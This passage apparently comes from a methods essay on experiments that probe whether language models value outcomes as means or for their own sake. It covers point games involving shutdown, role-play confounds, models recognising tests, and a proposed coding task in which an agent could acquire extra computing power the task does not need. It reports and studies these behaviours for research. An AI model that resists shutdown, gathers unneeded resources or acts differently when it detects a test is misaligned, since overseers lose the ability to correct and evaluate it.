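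For this test, they wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible outcomes. The first starting situation might have a 70% chance of leading to the good outcome, and the second a 20% chance. If a model values the starting situations only for what they lead to, their utilities should be

*U*₁ = 0.7*G* + 0.3*B* and *U*₂ = 0.2*G* + 0.8*B*,

where *G* and *B* are the values of the good and bad outcomes. With *G* = 10 and *B* = 0, the starting situations should be worth 7 and 2.

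Mazeika and colleagues searched for the outcome values that best explained all four utilities in a scenario and measured the remaining error. The error was substantially lower for larger models. It stayed high with unrealistic probabilities, so the good fit isn't simply due to the formula's flexibility. Larger models therefore seem to value these situations at least partly as means.

A small error does not rule out a weak intrinsic value. Suppose a model values each starting situation at half a point more than its prospects justify, giving utilities of 7.5 and 2.5. A fit that minimises squared error would raise its estimates of *G* and *B* slightly, leaving only about a quarter of a point unexplained in each situation. Estimating *G* and *B* separately, from choices that involve only outcomes, would reveal the full half point, although a model that overestimates the chance of the good outcome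 could produce a similar excess.

The model also gives up nothing when it states these preferences. The test could show that a model treats a key as a means in its stated preferences, but the model might still collect useless keys in a maze.

### What a point costs a model

Because the prompt in the one-point games tells the model to maximise points, a model that accepts a shutdown for the third point may just be following instructions closely. To check this, an experimenter can repeat the game with a neutral consequence, such as a change in screen colour, and with different instructions about how much the points matter. If the switching point for shutdown changes with the instructions, it partly measures obedience.

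Role-play is harder to rule out. The models in these experiments were trained on a great deal of human writing, including stories in which machines fear being switched off, and they may answer as such a machine would. They may also have learned from their developers how an assistant should talk about shutdown. Neither account requires the model to value its own operation. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain why the Claude models so rarely gave up points. One test is to have the model choose on behalf of an unrelated AI system that faces the same shutdown. If the answers are the same, they may reflect what the model has learned about how AI systems in general would or should act.

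A model may also recognise that it is in an experiment. In Tagliabue and Dung's pilot runs, Opus 4 often suggested someone was testing its reasoning or ethics. It made no such remarks in the main sessions, and the researchers suspect the letters in the pilot had challenged its values too directly. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Mikaelson and colleagues' prompts repeat the opening of the 2024 pain game almost word for word, so a model trained after that game was published may have seen the game and discussions of how models play it. Alexander and Kling withheld the name of their water-quality scale to make their survey harder to recognise, though a model could still know what economists expect from such surveys.

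Replacing stated points with performance on a real task would reduce several of these problems. Suppose a model has to fix a program, and its score is the number of automatic tests the program passes. The model can run a limited number of commands, and it can use some of them to acquire extra computing power that the task doesn't need. Runs without that option, with limits of 30 commands, 29 commands and so on, show how many passed tests the model loses for each command it diverts. The experimenter can then raise the number of commands needed to acquire the extra computing power until the model stops acquiring it. The prompt doesn't have to mention a trade-off, and the model gives up the kind of performance that its developers train it to achieve.
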